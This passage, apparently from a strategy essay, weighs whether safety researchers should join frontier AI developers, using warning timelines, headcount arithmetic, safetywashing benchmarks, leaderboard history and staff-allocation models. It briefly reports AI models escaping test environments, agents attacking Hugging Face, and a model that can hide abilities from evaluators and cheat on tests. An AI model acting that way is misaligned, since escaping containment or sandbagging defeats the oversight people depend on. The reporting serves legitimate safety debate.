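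### How long a warning takes to work

The dates in these cases give a rough measure of the time between a warning, or the event that prompted one, and a response.

| Event | What followed | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, 9 July 2026 | OpenAI admits it, 21 July | 12 days |
| The same attack | Outside investigators publish, 26 August | 48 days |
| Coxon's posts, 8 September 2026 | Trump signs a voluntary agreement with AI companies, late September | About 3 weeks |
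| The same posts | New York City Council hearing, 5 October | 27 days |
| *A Right to Warn*, June 2024 | SB 53's protections take effect, January 2026 | About 19 months |

Warnings don't necessarily cause the events that follow them. People were already worried when Coxon spoke, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had both broken out of test environments over the summer, and SB 53 had causes besides one open letter. Even so, the fastest responses came from people who could act without anyone else's agreement. Within days of Coxon's posts, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all said that AI development needed to slow down.

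Politicians also reacted quickly, but did less. Within days, three senators with very different views on AI had joined the same bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action, but the House had only four session days left before a six-week election recess, and its Republican leaders gave no sign of treating the matter as pressing. Many Democrats talked about what they would do in 2027. The agreement Trump signed in late September mostly lets the companies police themselves.

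If a one-month jump had begun on the day of Coxon's posts, it would have ended three days after the council hearing. A six-month jump would give investigators time to publish and executives or officials time to use their existing powers, but a legislature moving at the pace of SB 53 could not create new powers in time. In a fast takeoff, a warning is therefore most useful if someone already has the authority to act on it.

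Insiders can shorten the delay by preparing. They can find a lawyer and learn which office in the state attorney general's department would take the report. If they have already listed the test results that would make them call for a halt, as a guard against bias, they can use the same list to decide when to warn outsiders. The list doesn't help if the company moves them to other work before they see any of those results, which is one more reason to have several people inside who could give the same warning.

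## Whether joining speeds up AI or lends the developer credibility

A safety researcher works for the developer from the first week but may never get the chance to stop a training run or warn the public. Premise 6 in the case for working inside is that the researcher's presence does not do more harm than good. The researcher could do harm by directly helping to make models more capable, or by inventing safety methods that turn out to improve the company's products. Their presence could also make the company look responsible, which would help it hire, lobby and win public trust.

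80,000 Hours gives speeding up AI as the main reason not to take a job at a frontier developer, because faster progress leaves less time to reduce the risks. It thinks the overwhelming majority of jobs there speed up AI, including promoting products and courting investors. Jobs aimed directly at preventing catastrophe seem less likely to do so.

### The effect of one more researcher

Some invented numbers show how large the effect of one person might be. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and hires one more to work on capabilities, which raises its headcount by 0.1%. Extra people have to coordinate and share the same chips, so suppose that only half of the extra headcount turns into speed:

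0.1% × ½ = 0.05%

0.05% × 8,760 hours in a year ≈ 4.4 hours

Adding one researcher to the company's 1,000 puts it about 4.4 hours further ahead after a year. The new researcher's own effect is smaller because the company would probably have hired somebody else. If that other person would have produced 80% of the extra progress, the new researcher is responsible for 53 minutes.

80,000 Hours gives this discount little weight. A company usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, so the next candidate would probably have achieved less. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that these companies are short of talent, in which case another good applicant adds to the total instead of displacing someone. 80,000 Hours also sees a strong moral case against doing harmful work yourself, even if someone else would do it otherwise.

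Both small losses add up because they apply to everyone preparing for advanced AI. If 2,000 safety researchers each work 2,000 hours a year and lose 0.05% of that time, each loses one hour. Together they lose 2,000 hours, a full year's work for one person. One capabilities researcher therefore cancels the work of one safety researcher without the discount, or about ten weeks of it with the discount.

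If only a tenth of a safety researcher's work helps capabilities, that amounts to about five weeks of capabilities work a year, even before any discount. The benefit to safety outweighs this if the other nine-tenths is useful, but not if the job is a safety job in name only.

### What the headcount leaves out

An average does not show the effect of rare breakthroughs. Suppose a researcher has a 1 in 500 chance each year of finding an idea sooner than anyone else would, bringing progress forward by three months. Three months is 2,190 hours, so the expected effect is another 4.4 hours a year. Adding this to the 53 minutes makes the researcher's counterfactual effect six times as large. Very talented people should therefore worry about this harm more than the average suggests.

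The example also ignores other companies. If the new researcher came from a rival, the rival slows down a little and AI as a whole may not speed up. But an advance at one company can spread to others. 80,000 Hours reports that China's best models are only about six months behind America's, partly because Chinese companies copy American models on an industrial scale. Exciting results also attract more investment. One specialist quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* thought that anyone working in AI should choose a company that publishes nothing and doesn't try to push the limits of capability.

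Research automation changes the calculation most. Anthropic said in 2026 that Claude was writing 80% of its code, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* Suppose AI does the work of 9,000 researchers at the invented company, alongside its 1,000 people. One more person then adds only 0.01% to the labour and brings progress forward by 26 minutes a year. But someone who makes the AI researchers 1% more productive adds the equivalent of 90 people and brings progress forward by 39 hours a year.

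The work a person does therefore matters far more than the fact that they joined. In *It's time for frontier AI staff to reassess their work* (2026), Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours argues that helping with capabilities looks worse than it used to, especially if it brings automated AI research closer. He also sees less and less need for people to help with purely commercial work. A safety researcher who builds tools or test environments for AI agents should check whether the company also uses them to train better automated researchers.

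### How a safety method became a product method

The best-known example of safety work that sped up AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It started as an answer to the safety problem of training an AI to do what people want when nobody can write the goal down as a formula. In 2017, a team from OpenAI and DeepMind that included Christiano, Leike and Amodei showed people pairs of short clips of an AI's behaviour and asked which was better. A second model learned to predict their choices, and the AI then trained to get high scores from that model. After about 900 comparisons, a simulated robot could do a backflip, although nobody had written a formula for one.

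OpenAI then applied the method, which was meant to make AI follow human wishes, to language models by having people rank written answers. In 2022, it found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI used a similar method to train ChatGPT, the industry's first mass-market chatbot, which it released at the end of that year.

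80,000 Hours accepts that RLHF has arguably sped up the whole field, but guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk overall, even when it speeds up AI. One of the anonymous specialists gave the reason that aligning a language model makes it more useful but doesn't give it a much better understanding of the world, and that understanding is a key driver of misalignment risk.

The weakness in this defence is that useful products bring in money from investors, who pay for bigger models, and bigger models do understand the world better. The size of the harm depends on how long it would have taken someone else to make a chatbot that followed instructions. It probably wouldn't have taken very long, because every company with a language model had a commercial reason to try. But even a delay of a few months would outweigh the hours in the headcount example many times over.

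Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, credits Christiano with inventing RLHF at OpenAI. Christiano now wants AI companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their model weights and research secrets, and he has recently joined OpenAI's board. He has warned about AI risk for years, so carelessness about safety can't explain his method's effect on the industry. A researcher who joins a developer today can't be sure how the company will use their work either.

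Another specialist pointed out that safety work can also do harm without making a model more capable, because it may hide evidence of a deeper problem or persuade a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

### What safety benchmarks measure

One way to spot safety work that is really capabilities work is to examine the benchmarks used to measure its progress. For dozens of chat models and safety benchmarks, *Safetywashing* (2024) compared the models' safety scores with their general capability and the computing power used to train them. If scores on a safety benchmark rise and fall with capability, the benchmark is probably measuring capability.

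Five invented models show the method:

| Model | General capability | Safety test A | Safety test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 45 | 60 |
| 2 | 50 | 52 | 55 |
| 3 | 60 | 61 | 62 |
| 4 | 70 | 68 | 54 |
| 5 | 80 | 81 | 61 |
| Correlation with capability | | 0.99 | 0.04 |

Anyone who knows a model's capability can predict its score on test A almost perfectly. A company could raise that score just by training a larger model, and then announce that its models were getting safer. Test B measures something other than capability, but it isn't necessarily a good test, since random numbers would also have a near-zero correlation with capability.

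*Safetywashing* found that many safety benchmarks were highly correlated with capability. The properties they measure can still be important. A more capable model may really be more truthful, for example. But the company would have made the model more capable anyway, so a safety researcher who spends a year raising scores on these benchmarks adds little to safety and may speed up capabilities.

The clearest sign that some newer tests measure something other than capability came in September 2026, when GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessors on deception. A test that only tracked capability would be unlikely to give a newer model a worse result. But a model may be able to hide the behavior these newer tests look for. Wiblin lists six worrying results in OpenAI's own documentation for Astra, including that the model can pretend to lack an ability without getting caught. He thinks safety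 tests need a "credibility revolution" to stop misleading the public. A researcher who publishes a reassuring score that later turns out to be wrong may do more harm by lending the company credibility than by speeding up its research.

### Whether Anthropic does more good than harm

Ellen argues that looking serious about safety helps companies recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and market their products. Such a company could also use its alignment work to fend off stricter rules. Rogero thinks people can easily take part in safetywashing without meaning to. Critics have often made this argument about Anthropic because it has the strongest reputation for safety. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought Anthropic's plan rested on trusting its leaders to behave better than their rivals when AI became dangerous. Without that trust, he thought, Anthropic was just one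 more competitor in an arms race.

The headcount example also applies to hiring. If a respected safety researcher's presence persuades two engineers to join who would otherwise have left the industry, the capabilities staff grows by two, which speeds up the developer by about 8.8 hours a year. That could easily exceed the researcher's own contribution to capabilities. If the engineers would otherwise have joined a rival, the net effect could be close to zero.

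Carlsmith thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world on balance, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He says that frontier companies are in an unusually good position to do certain useful things, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. They include:

- setting good standards for the rest of the industry;
- doing alignment research on the strongest models and sharing it;
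- publishing evidence of frightening behaviour;
- switching a great deal of effort to automated alignment research at the right time;
- supporting good regulation, or a pause.

He thinks these outweigh the harm Anthropic does by adding to the race, and he feels worse about the future when he imagines the AI industry without the company.

Carlsmith admits that this thought experiment is harder than it looks. If Anthropic didn't exist, some of its staff might be strengthening safety work at universities, in government or at other developers. He is also wary of counting on Anthropic to do good things that would badly damage its business.

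His caution about costly actions seems well founded. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's 2023 safety policy influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which created similar policies within a year. This was a benefit, but it required fairly little sacrifice from Anthropic. More recently, the company promoted legislation in Congress that, according to 80,000 Hours, would leave fewer ways to halt a dangerous training run. Anthropic's reputation for safety would have helped it in both cases, since other companies copy a developer they think is careful and politicians are more likely to listen to one. That reputation benefits the world only if the company uses it well, and since going public Anthropic has had to answer to shareholders.

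Staff can also use their credibility for their own ends. Clark reports that in the summer of 2026, about 1,337 employees of the main Western AI developers, including chief scientists and company cofounders, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. One signatory, Drake Thomas of Anthropic, put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at about 40%, according to Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*. The request carried weight because it came from people who build the technology and would lose something themselves if development slowed.

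But statements like these raise a question that Thompson (2026) asks in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*. If people at these companies think they may be building something that could destroy the world, why are they building it? When employees sign a warning but stay, some of the public will conclude that the danger can't be as serious as they say.

### Doing good inside a harmful company

Carlsmith doesn't think the case for his own job depends on whether Anthropic is good for the world. As a first approximation, he says, a new employee strengthens whatever the organisation is already doing, so joining a harmful company does harm. But the employee's own work can push in a better direction, and that may matter more:

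effect of joining = share of the company's overall effect + effect of the employee's own work

Suppose a company's overall effect is −1,000 on some scale and a new employee makes everything it does 0.05% bigger. The employee's share is −0.5, so joining is still worthwhile if their own work is worth more than 0.5. If the company's effect were +1,000 instead, their share would be +0.5, so the dispute about the company changes the total by only one unit. That hardly matters for a researcher whose safety work is worth 10, but for an engineer in sales support whose work has no separate effect, whether joining Anthropic does good or harm depends entirely on who is right about the company.

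This supports Carlsmith's view for people who do safety work, but only if the share stays small. Senior staff and people with a public reputation account for more than 0.05% of what makes a company look trustworthy. They are also better placed to do good, so being well known increases both the possible benefit and the possible harm of joining.

Even if the expected benefits of joining outweigh the harms, somebody might think it wrong to take part in a project that endangers everyone. Carlsmith doesn't settle this in general. He relies on a fairly strong intuition that people such as Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez, who work on safety at Anthropic, are doing the right thing. Intuitions about people one knows and respects are weak evidence, though they might persuade someone who shares them.

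### What 80,000 Hours asked and what it advises

80,000 Hours asked 22 people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take jobs that advance capabilities. It chose people it thought well informed and knew to have a range of views, and published the 11 replies without names. The replies ranged from outright rejection to the view that such work is often worthwhile:

- One thought that bringing advanced AI closer, while nobody knows how to control it, completely outweighs any benefit of having influence inside.
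- Another listed six considerations, some in favour and some against, and judged them about equally important.
- A third wished AI companies would slow down, but thought that junior staff gain more in skills than they add in harm.
- A fourth thought that companies have such strong incentives to advance capabilities that a few readers of careers advice would add little.

Two of the respondents, who both saw some value in these jobs, warned that people who work at AI companies tend to become less worried about the risks without hearing a good argument for it. One advised keeping friends who worry about AI risk. The respondents' reasons are useful, but the replies can't show what most experts think, since 80,000 Hours chose whom to ask and only half answered. 80,000 Hours also ran two follow-up surveys while writing and revising its career guide.

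Its advice has changed a good deal since then:

| Date | What 80,000 Hours advised |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | The three leading companies seem "reasonably inclined towards safety". Many jobs that advance capabilities, especially junior ones, won't be harmful and may help. |
| August 2024 | Avoid jobs that mainly boost the company's success, unless you really trust its leaders. Jobs aimed at safety can still be among the best available. |
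| April 2025 | The whole organisation shifts its focus towards advanced AI. |
| July 2026 | The job board drops senior and mid-career posts in global health, animal welfare and climate change. |
| Later in 2026 | All staff at AI companies should reconsider whether their job is the best thing they can do. |

The 2023 version already called advancing capabilities "probably harmful" overall, but it gave more weight to what junior staff learn than to the direct effect of their work. When Ellen objected to 80,000 Hours listing jobs at AI companies on its job board, Benjamin Hilton, who then worked there, replied that even jobs outside safety could be the best step for some readers. The organisation became more wary after Altman returned to OpenAI and the Superalignment team collapsed.

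80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) describes the new focus as a bet that may not pay off. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost any intellectual work at least as well as people.) By July 2026 the organisation thought it quite plausible that AI would transform the world within five years. Its *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) calls the situation "all-hands-on-deck".

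As 80,000 Hours grew more worried that AI would arrive soon, it also became more selective about jobs at the companies building it. This suggests it did not think a short deadline was enough reason for safety-minded people to take any job they can get at a developer. Wiblin tells staff that their window to organise and influence events keeps shrinking, but he also points to new opportunities outside the companies.

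### Whether a fast takeoff makes the harms worse

A fast takeoff makes the time before it more valuable, and so makes direct help to capabilities more harmful. One of the anonymous specialists gave an example that shows why. Imagine a safety problem that takes 20 years to solve without advanced AI to study, and 10 years with it. If people work on the problem for *b* years before advanced AI arrives and *a* years afterwards, they solve it in time if:

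*b* / 20 + *a* / 10 ≥ 1

If disaster would come five years after advanced AI arrives, safety researchers need a head start of 10 years. If a fast takeoff leaves them only three months, they need 19½ years. Nearly all the work then has to be done before takeoff, and each week that capabilities research takes away is harder to replace.

AI might make up for this by doing the safety research itself. If it could do ten years' work on the problem in three months, no head start would be needed. Carlsmith considers such help one of humanity's main hopes, but he thinks a plan that depends on it is nowhere near good enough, because people would be relying on systems they had little experience with and couldn't easily check.

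Some argue that speeding up AI now would make the eventual takeoff slower. The world's stock of chips keeps growing whether or not research advances, so a takeoff that starts later starts with more chips. By the square-root formula for research speed, four times as many chips for experiments would double the pace of research. Researchers call this a hardware overhang, and 80,000 Hours accepts that it's a real possibility. It was a better reason to work on capabilities a few years ago, when extra time with weaker models would have been useful. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress has already doubled in speed, someone who starts work on capabilities now is more likely to bring the takeoff forward than to make it slower.

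Safety methods that improve products speed up AI development more when AI is doing the research. An agent that cheats on its tests or ignores instructions is a poor researcher, so training it to behave makes automated research faster. It also makes the agent more useful for safety research, and it isn't clear which effect is larger. Wiblin advises against patching the visible symptoms of deep problems that nobody is solving. Such a fix lets the company hand more work to its models while the underlying danger remains. Monitoring is less likely to do this harm, since OpenAI's new system uses a lot of computing power and has slowed the company's research.

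A developer's credibility does most of its harm before a fast takeoff starts. In a takeoff lasting one month, the developer has little time to hire people or lobby for new laws. But governments would have to create any powers to inspect or halt its internal research in advance, and a developer with a reputation for safety is better able to persuade them that those powers are unnecessary. Without them, officials would have to rely on what the developer tells them during takeoff, and its good reputation would make them slower to doubt it.

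New recruits can reduce this harm by stating their reservations publicly when they join. Carlsmith published his essay partly so that nobody would mistake his taking the job for a general endorsement of Anthropic. In it he says that Anthropic has no adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that a wiser world wouldn't allow any company to try. A recruit who isn't free to make such criticisms in public should assume that outsiders will see their joining as an endorsement of the company.

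## Predicting which developer will lead and the cost of choosing wrong

Premise 5 in the case for working inside is that safety staff work at the developer where the jump happens. But they have to choose an employer months or years before anyone can know which developer that will be. The leading developer is the one whose best systems, released or not, are the most capable when the jump happens, so a researcher who joins today's leader is betting that it will still lead on a date nobody knows.

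### How often the lead has changed hands

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score for each model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on this index, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The index omits models from before 2023, so the record starts with GPT-4, which OpenAI released less than four months after ChatGPT. Using the scores as they stood on 1 September 2026, these are the periods each company spent at the top:

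| Company | Model that took the lead | Score | From | Days at the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 126.2 | 14 March 2023 | 352 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 | 29 February 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.6 | 9 April 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini | 136.6 | 12 September 2024 | 200 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 31 March 2025 | 16 |
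| OpenAI | o3 | 147.1 | 16 April 2025 | 216 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 11 December 2025 | 180 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 9 June 2026 | 84 so far |

The lead changed hands nine times in three and a half years, but only three companies held it. OpenAI led for about 80% of the period. It lost first place five times and regained it within three months each time, most recently with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Companies held the lead for a median of 12 weeks at a time, and individual models for less. Epoch AI found that the 17 models that led after GPT-4 stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks.

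Any gain in score counts as a change of leader, so many of these leads were tiny. The best models have gained about 14 points a year since the autumn of 2024, so Fable 5's lead of 0.8 points over OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro equals about three weeks of progress. The margin of error on Fable 5's score ran from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to more than five months of progress. In an earlier version of the same data, GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead by 0.3 points.

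### Where the lead stands in late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have been level since October. Lee reported scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. By 23 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had caught up with Astra (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). A month later the two companies' best public models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were tied again at about 174, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026). The website Globaia, which charts the same index, counts 12 changes of leader up to that score, three more than in the table.

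Google has moved fastest. In mid-August its best public model scored 157.1, slightly below Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Ten weeks later Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, level with Fable 5.1, which brought Google closer to the top than it had been since February.

Commentators agree that two companies now lead but disagree on which two. Parekh names Anthropic and OpenAI. Pejic (2026) seems to see Google as Anthropic's real rival. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* describes OpenAI as caught in a "down-round trap", meaning it may have to sell shares for less than earlier investors paid. A company short of money can't keep buying chips, so finances may affect who leads in 2028 more than current scores do.

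### Why a public ranking can name the wrong leader

The ranking depends on what the tests measure. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. On 4 September Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs its own tests, put Fable 5.1 first and Astra second. In November it put Fable 5.2 first, while Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, put GPT-6.2 Astra first on a test of 11 valuable fields but called it bad at software engineering. Todd thinks the ability to carry out long coding tasks matters most for starting the research feedback loop. If so, the companies' order in software engineering matters more for a fast takeoff than their overall order, and Anthropic was ahead in software engineering in the autumn.

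A benchmark score also depends on how much computing power the test allows. Fable 5.2 topped Artificial Analysis' index, but it took an average of 45 minutes per task and produced almost four times as much text as the median model (O'Shei, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, 2026). A developer can run its own models for longer than any customer would pay for.

More importantly, these rankings leave out unreleased models. In spring 2026 OpenAI led the index, but Anthropic had already built Mythos. Epoch hadn't scored Mythos, so outsiders estimated its score at about 161, which Todd thought slightly too high. OpenAI's best public model until 23 April scored 158.6. If the estimate was roughly right, Anthropic had the strongest known model for some weeks while OpenAI led the public ranking. OpenAI may also have had a stronger model that nobody outside the company could see.

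In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal measure of how well its models predict the next word of a text, where lower is better. Parekh read the values off the chart as about 0.78 for GPT-6 Astra, 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.73 for an unreleased model. The improvement from the newest public model to the unreleased one is therefore larger than the improvement between the two public releases. But these figures don't help anyone rank the companies, because each one measures prediction on its own data.

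Computing power is easier to compare from outside, though only roughly. Parekh puts Anthropic's commitments to buy it at about $895 billion and OpenAI's at about $750 billion. If the companies' chips for experiments were in the same ratio and their research labour were equal, the square-root formula for research speed would make Anthropic about 9% faster. However, these commitments cover purchases over years, and research speed in a jump depends on how many chips a company has that day and how many of them it gives to research.

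Research automation may matter more than either. Suppose two developers are tied on the index, but one improves at 14 points a year and the other, whose AI does more of its research, improves at 28. After six months the second is 7 points ahead, which is half a year of progress at the slower rate, and the initial ranking would have given no sign of this. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled suggests that differences of this size are possible. A high score also doesn't show that a model can do the research. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard for an employee.

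A fast takeoff would also magnify small leads. If progress ran at 20 times the normal speed, as in Erdil's extreme case, a rival three weeks behind on the same path would trail by what used to be 60 weeks of progress. A lead too small to show up in any ranking today could therefore decide which company matters, and nobody would know until the takeoff had started.

### How forecasts of the leader have fared

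*Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*, published early that year by the forecasting company FutureSearch, predicted which company would lead at the end of the year. It ranked five developers on each of model quality, data, computing power, talent and research automation. Google had the best average rank at 2.0, followed by Anthropic at 2.6 and OpenAI at 2.8. The author still picked Anthropic, because talent and research automation seemed to matter more than the other factors. Counting those two factors double puts Anthropic ahead, at 2.1 to Google's 2.3.

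The pick has done fairly well. In November Anthropic came first on one broad test, tied for first on another and trailed OpenAI on a third. FutureSearch was also right that a shortage of computing power wouldn't hold Anthropic back much. It ranked Anthropic last of the five on computing power, but Anthropic's spending there is growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. The forecast was less clear about the runner-up, giving Google and OpenAI "perhaps a tied second place". One nearly correct forecast is weak evidence that the next will be accurate, and this one also depended on weights its author chose by judgement.

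A simple way to predict the lead is to assume that whichever company leads the index now will also lead it in six months. Applied on the first day of each month from April 2023 to March 2026, this rule was right 21 times out of 36, or 58%. It was right for 20 of the 29 months that started with OpenAI in front, but for only one of the seven that started with another company in front. Always predicting OpenAI would have been right 26 times, but that choice would have looked less obvious in 2023, before anyone had seen the record, and it was wrong for all of July, August and the start of September 2026.

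Six months is a short horizon for a career decision, so anyone choosing a job now for a jump in 2028 will probably do worse than 58%.

### Spreading 100 researchers over three developers

A field can reduce the cost of a wrong guess by placing people at several developers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers A, B and C have a 50%, 30% and 20% chance of leading when the jump comes, and that the field has 100 safety researchers to place. Only those at the leader make a difference, and their value grows with the square root of their number, so four times as many people do twice as much good. The expected value is:

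0.5√a + 0.3√b + 0.2√c, where a + b + c = 100

At the best split, moving one person from one developer to another gains nothing. One more person at A adds about 0.5 / (2√a), where 0.5 is A's chance of leading and a is its number of staff. The same formula applies to B and C with their own chances. These amounts are equal when √a, √b and √c are in the ratio 0.5 : 0.3 : 0.2, so staff numbers should be in proportion to the squares of the chances, 0.25 : 0.09 : 0.04. For 100 people, that puts 65.8 at A, 23.7 at B and 10.5 at C.

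| Staff at A, B and C | Value if A leads | If B leads | If C leads | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 0, 0 | 10.00 | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |
| 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 5.77 | 5.77 | 5.77 | 5.77 |
| 50, 30, 20 | 7.07 | 5.48 | 4.47 | 6.07 |
| 65.8, 23.7, 10.5 | 8.11 | 4.87 | 3.24 | 6.16 |

Sending every researcher to the developer most likely to lead is the worst of these plans, because half the time nobody is at the developer that ends up leading. With three developers, it beats an even split only if the favourite's chance of leading is above 58%. The leader on the index was still leading six months later almost exactly that often.

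The even split loses only 6% of the best possible value, and it doesn't require anyone to know the odds. Suppose the field uses the split that is best for its forecast, but B really has the 50% chance and A the 30%. The expected value falls to 5.52, which is worse than an even split. A field that doesn't trust its forecasts should lean only slightly towards the favourite.

A single researcher can join only one company. In the second section's example, the argument for being inside had at most a 10% chance of applying. A researcher who joins A has a 50% chance of being at the right company, which lowers that to at most 5%.

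### Where one more person adds most

Developers already have safety staff, and a newcomer adds less where there are many. The model gives a simple rule:

value of one more person ≈ chance of leading / (2 × √existing staff)

A developer with 200 safety staff and a 50% chance of leading scores 0.018. One with 5 safety staff and a 10% chance scores 0.022, so the outsider is the better choice even though it is five times less likely to lead. It remains the better choice as long as its chance of leading is above about 8%. But three more hires, bringing the outsider to eight safety staff, would make the two equal. If 20 researchers all chose the outsider without telling each other, most of them would have done better at the favourite.

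### When the model fails

Under the square-root assumption, the first person at a developer achieves more than any later one. Some commenters on *Ten people on the inside* doubted this, since ten ordinary safety researchers might achieve almost nothing. If a team needed 50 people to have any effect, the best plan would be to put 50 at A, 50 at B and none at C, for an expected value of 5.66. If value grew in direct proportion to staff, everyone should go to the developer most likely to lead. The case for spreading out therefore depends on small teams being useful.

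The chances of leading are also fixed in the model. But if safety staff help a company hire, improve its products or look trustworthy, they make that company more likely to lead. Sending two-thirds of the field to A could raise its chance of leading above 50%, which would be bad if A is careless.

The model gives no value to work at developers other than the leader, but a researcher at a company that falls behind can still produce research that another developer can adopt. Choosing the wrong company therefore matters less than the model implies for people who do such research, but just as much for people whose job is to monitor one company's internal systems.

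Finally, the model assumes that only one company leads and that all three need help equally. Both assumptions are false in the cases that worry Shlegeris most.

### One careless leader or several careless equals

In Shlegeris's scenario in *Ten people on the inside*, either one careless company is clearly ahead of the rest, or several companies are tied and some of them are careless. If three companies were tied and each independently had a 40% chance of being careless, the chance that at least one was careless would be 1 − 0.6³, or 78%.

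The best allocation depends on which version comes true. If three equally matched developers all run dangerous systems at once, staff at each of them matter, and the field should add up the value at all three instead of weighting each developer's value by its chance of leading. An even split then gives 17.3, compared with 16.2 for the split that was best for a single leader and 10 for putting everyone at A. The reason to place staff at the likely leader weakens as the race gets closer, and the race on the index is now about as close as it has ever been.

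The work also depends on who leads. If one careless company leads, Shlegeris thinks the careful companies behind it should perhaps prioritize research the leader could import over making their own systems safer. If several careless companies are about equal, staff at one of them should concentrate on preventing a disaster there and give up on using their access to produce research for everyone, because people at other companies can do that.

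He thinks another recruit adds much less at Anthropic than at a company with few safety staff, which follows the same reasoning as the formula for one more person. He still thinks a job at Anthropic might make sense, especially for someone who considers it a good place to do research that others can use. He usually advises people against leaving companies with very few safety staff, though this depends on their skills.

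Most of the people he knew who had left such companies found the work very unpleasant and thought their research would go better elsewhere. This is a serious objection to the formula, which assumes that a person would achieve as much at any company. If hostile managers halved what a researcher could achieve at the developer with 5 safety staff, the value of joining would fall from 0.022 to 0.011, below the favourite's 0.018. The case for joining the small team is therefore stronger for people who can work in an unfriendly place.

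### Moving once the leader is known

Researchers could avoid guessing if they could wait until the leader was clear and then move there. In an extension of the invented example, 80 of the 100 people are split in the same proportions as before, and the other 20 wait to join whichever developer turns out to lead. The expected value rises from 6.16 to 7.20 if those 20 arrive in time, and falls to 5.51 if they arrive too late to matter. Holding them back is worthwhile if they have more than about a 39% chance of arriving in time.

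Recognising that one company has pulled ahead would be hard in a fast takeoff. A commenter on Shlegeris's essay pointed out that even a rival developer would struggle to be sure of this, because companies keep some of their capabilities private. The commenter thought it might help if companies could prove a lead without revealing how to copy it, perhaps combined with enforceable promises from the others to give way. Nobody has built such a system, and the commenter found it hard to imagine any company yielding to a leader it considered irresponsible.

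Suppose a researcher then needs one month to recognise the leader, two to apply and interview, one to give notice, and three to earn enough trust to see the important systems. The whole move would take seven months, so a six-month jump would end before the researcher had that access. Seven months is also more than twice the median time a company has spent at the top of the index, so in a slower race the lead might well change again before the newcomer had any influence.

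Noncompete agreements are less of an obstacle in California, which voids most of them, than in Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters and courts have traditionally enforced reasonable ones. Confidentiality duties apply in both places. A researcher who moved between frontier developers during a takeoff would know secrets that the old employer wanted to protect, and the new employer might suspect them of spying. Unsold shares in the old company would also create a conflict of interest.

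Trust is probably the hardest of these obstacles to overcome quickly. By then the company may have moved the key project to a small secret group or stopped hiring people who worry about misalignment. It would be very unlikely to hire a stranger who applied because the company had become dangerous. Epoch AI keeps a daily archive of job adverts at Anthropic and OpenAI, so outsiders could notice if either company suddenly stopped advertising safety jobs, but by then it would be too late to apply.

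The people held back would need useful work in the meantime, perhaps at a university, an evaluator or a government body. They would be more likely to arrive in time if they had already done some of the slow steps, such as collaborating with staff at each likely leader, agreeing on terms for access or passing a background check. Having worked at several developers also helps. Coxon, for instance, worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic before he resigned, so he had earned some trust at each. But a company can withdraw that trust quickly, and former staff who have criticised it in public are unlikely to get back in.

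## Dividing safety researchers among developers, universities and government

Dividing 100 researchers among three companies leaves out universities, government and independent research groups. A full allocation also has to include the number of people at each of these. Most safety researchers probably work in such places already, though nobody has a reliable count.

### Who works where

The most detailed attempt, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), dates from September of that year. Its author searched for organisations that work on AI safety, looked at their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, and then made an intuitive guess at each one's full-time staff. The total was about 600 people in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. Sorting the entries by type of employer gives this split:

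| Employer | Technical research | Policy, governance and advocacy |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | 90 | 20 |
| Universities | 131 | 53 |
| British, American and EU public bodies | 51 | 85 |
| Nonprofits, smaller companies and others | 332 | 331 |
| Total | 604 | 489 |

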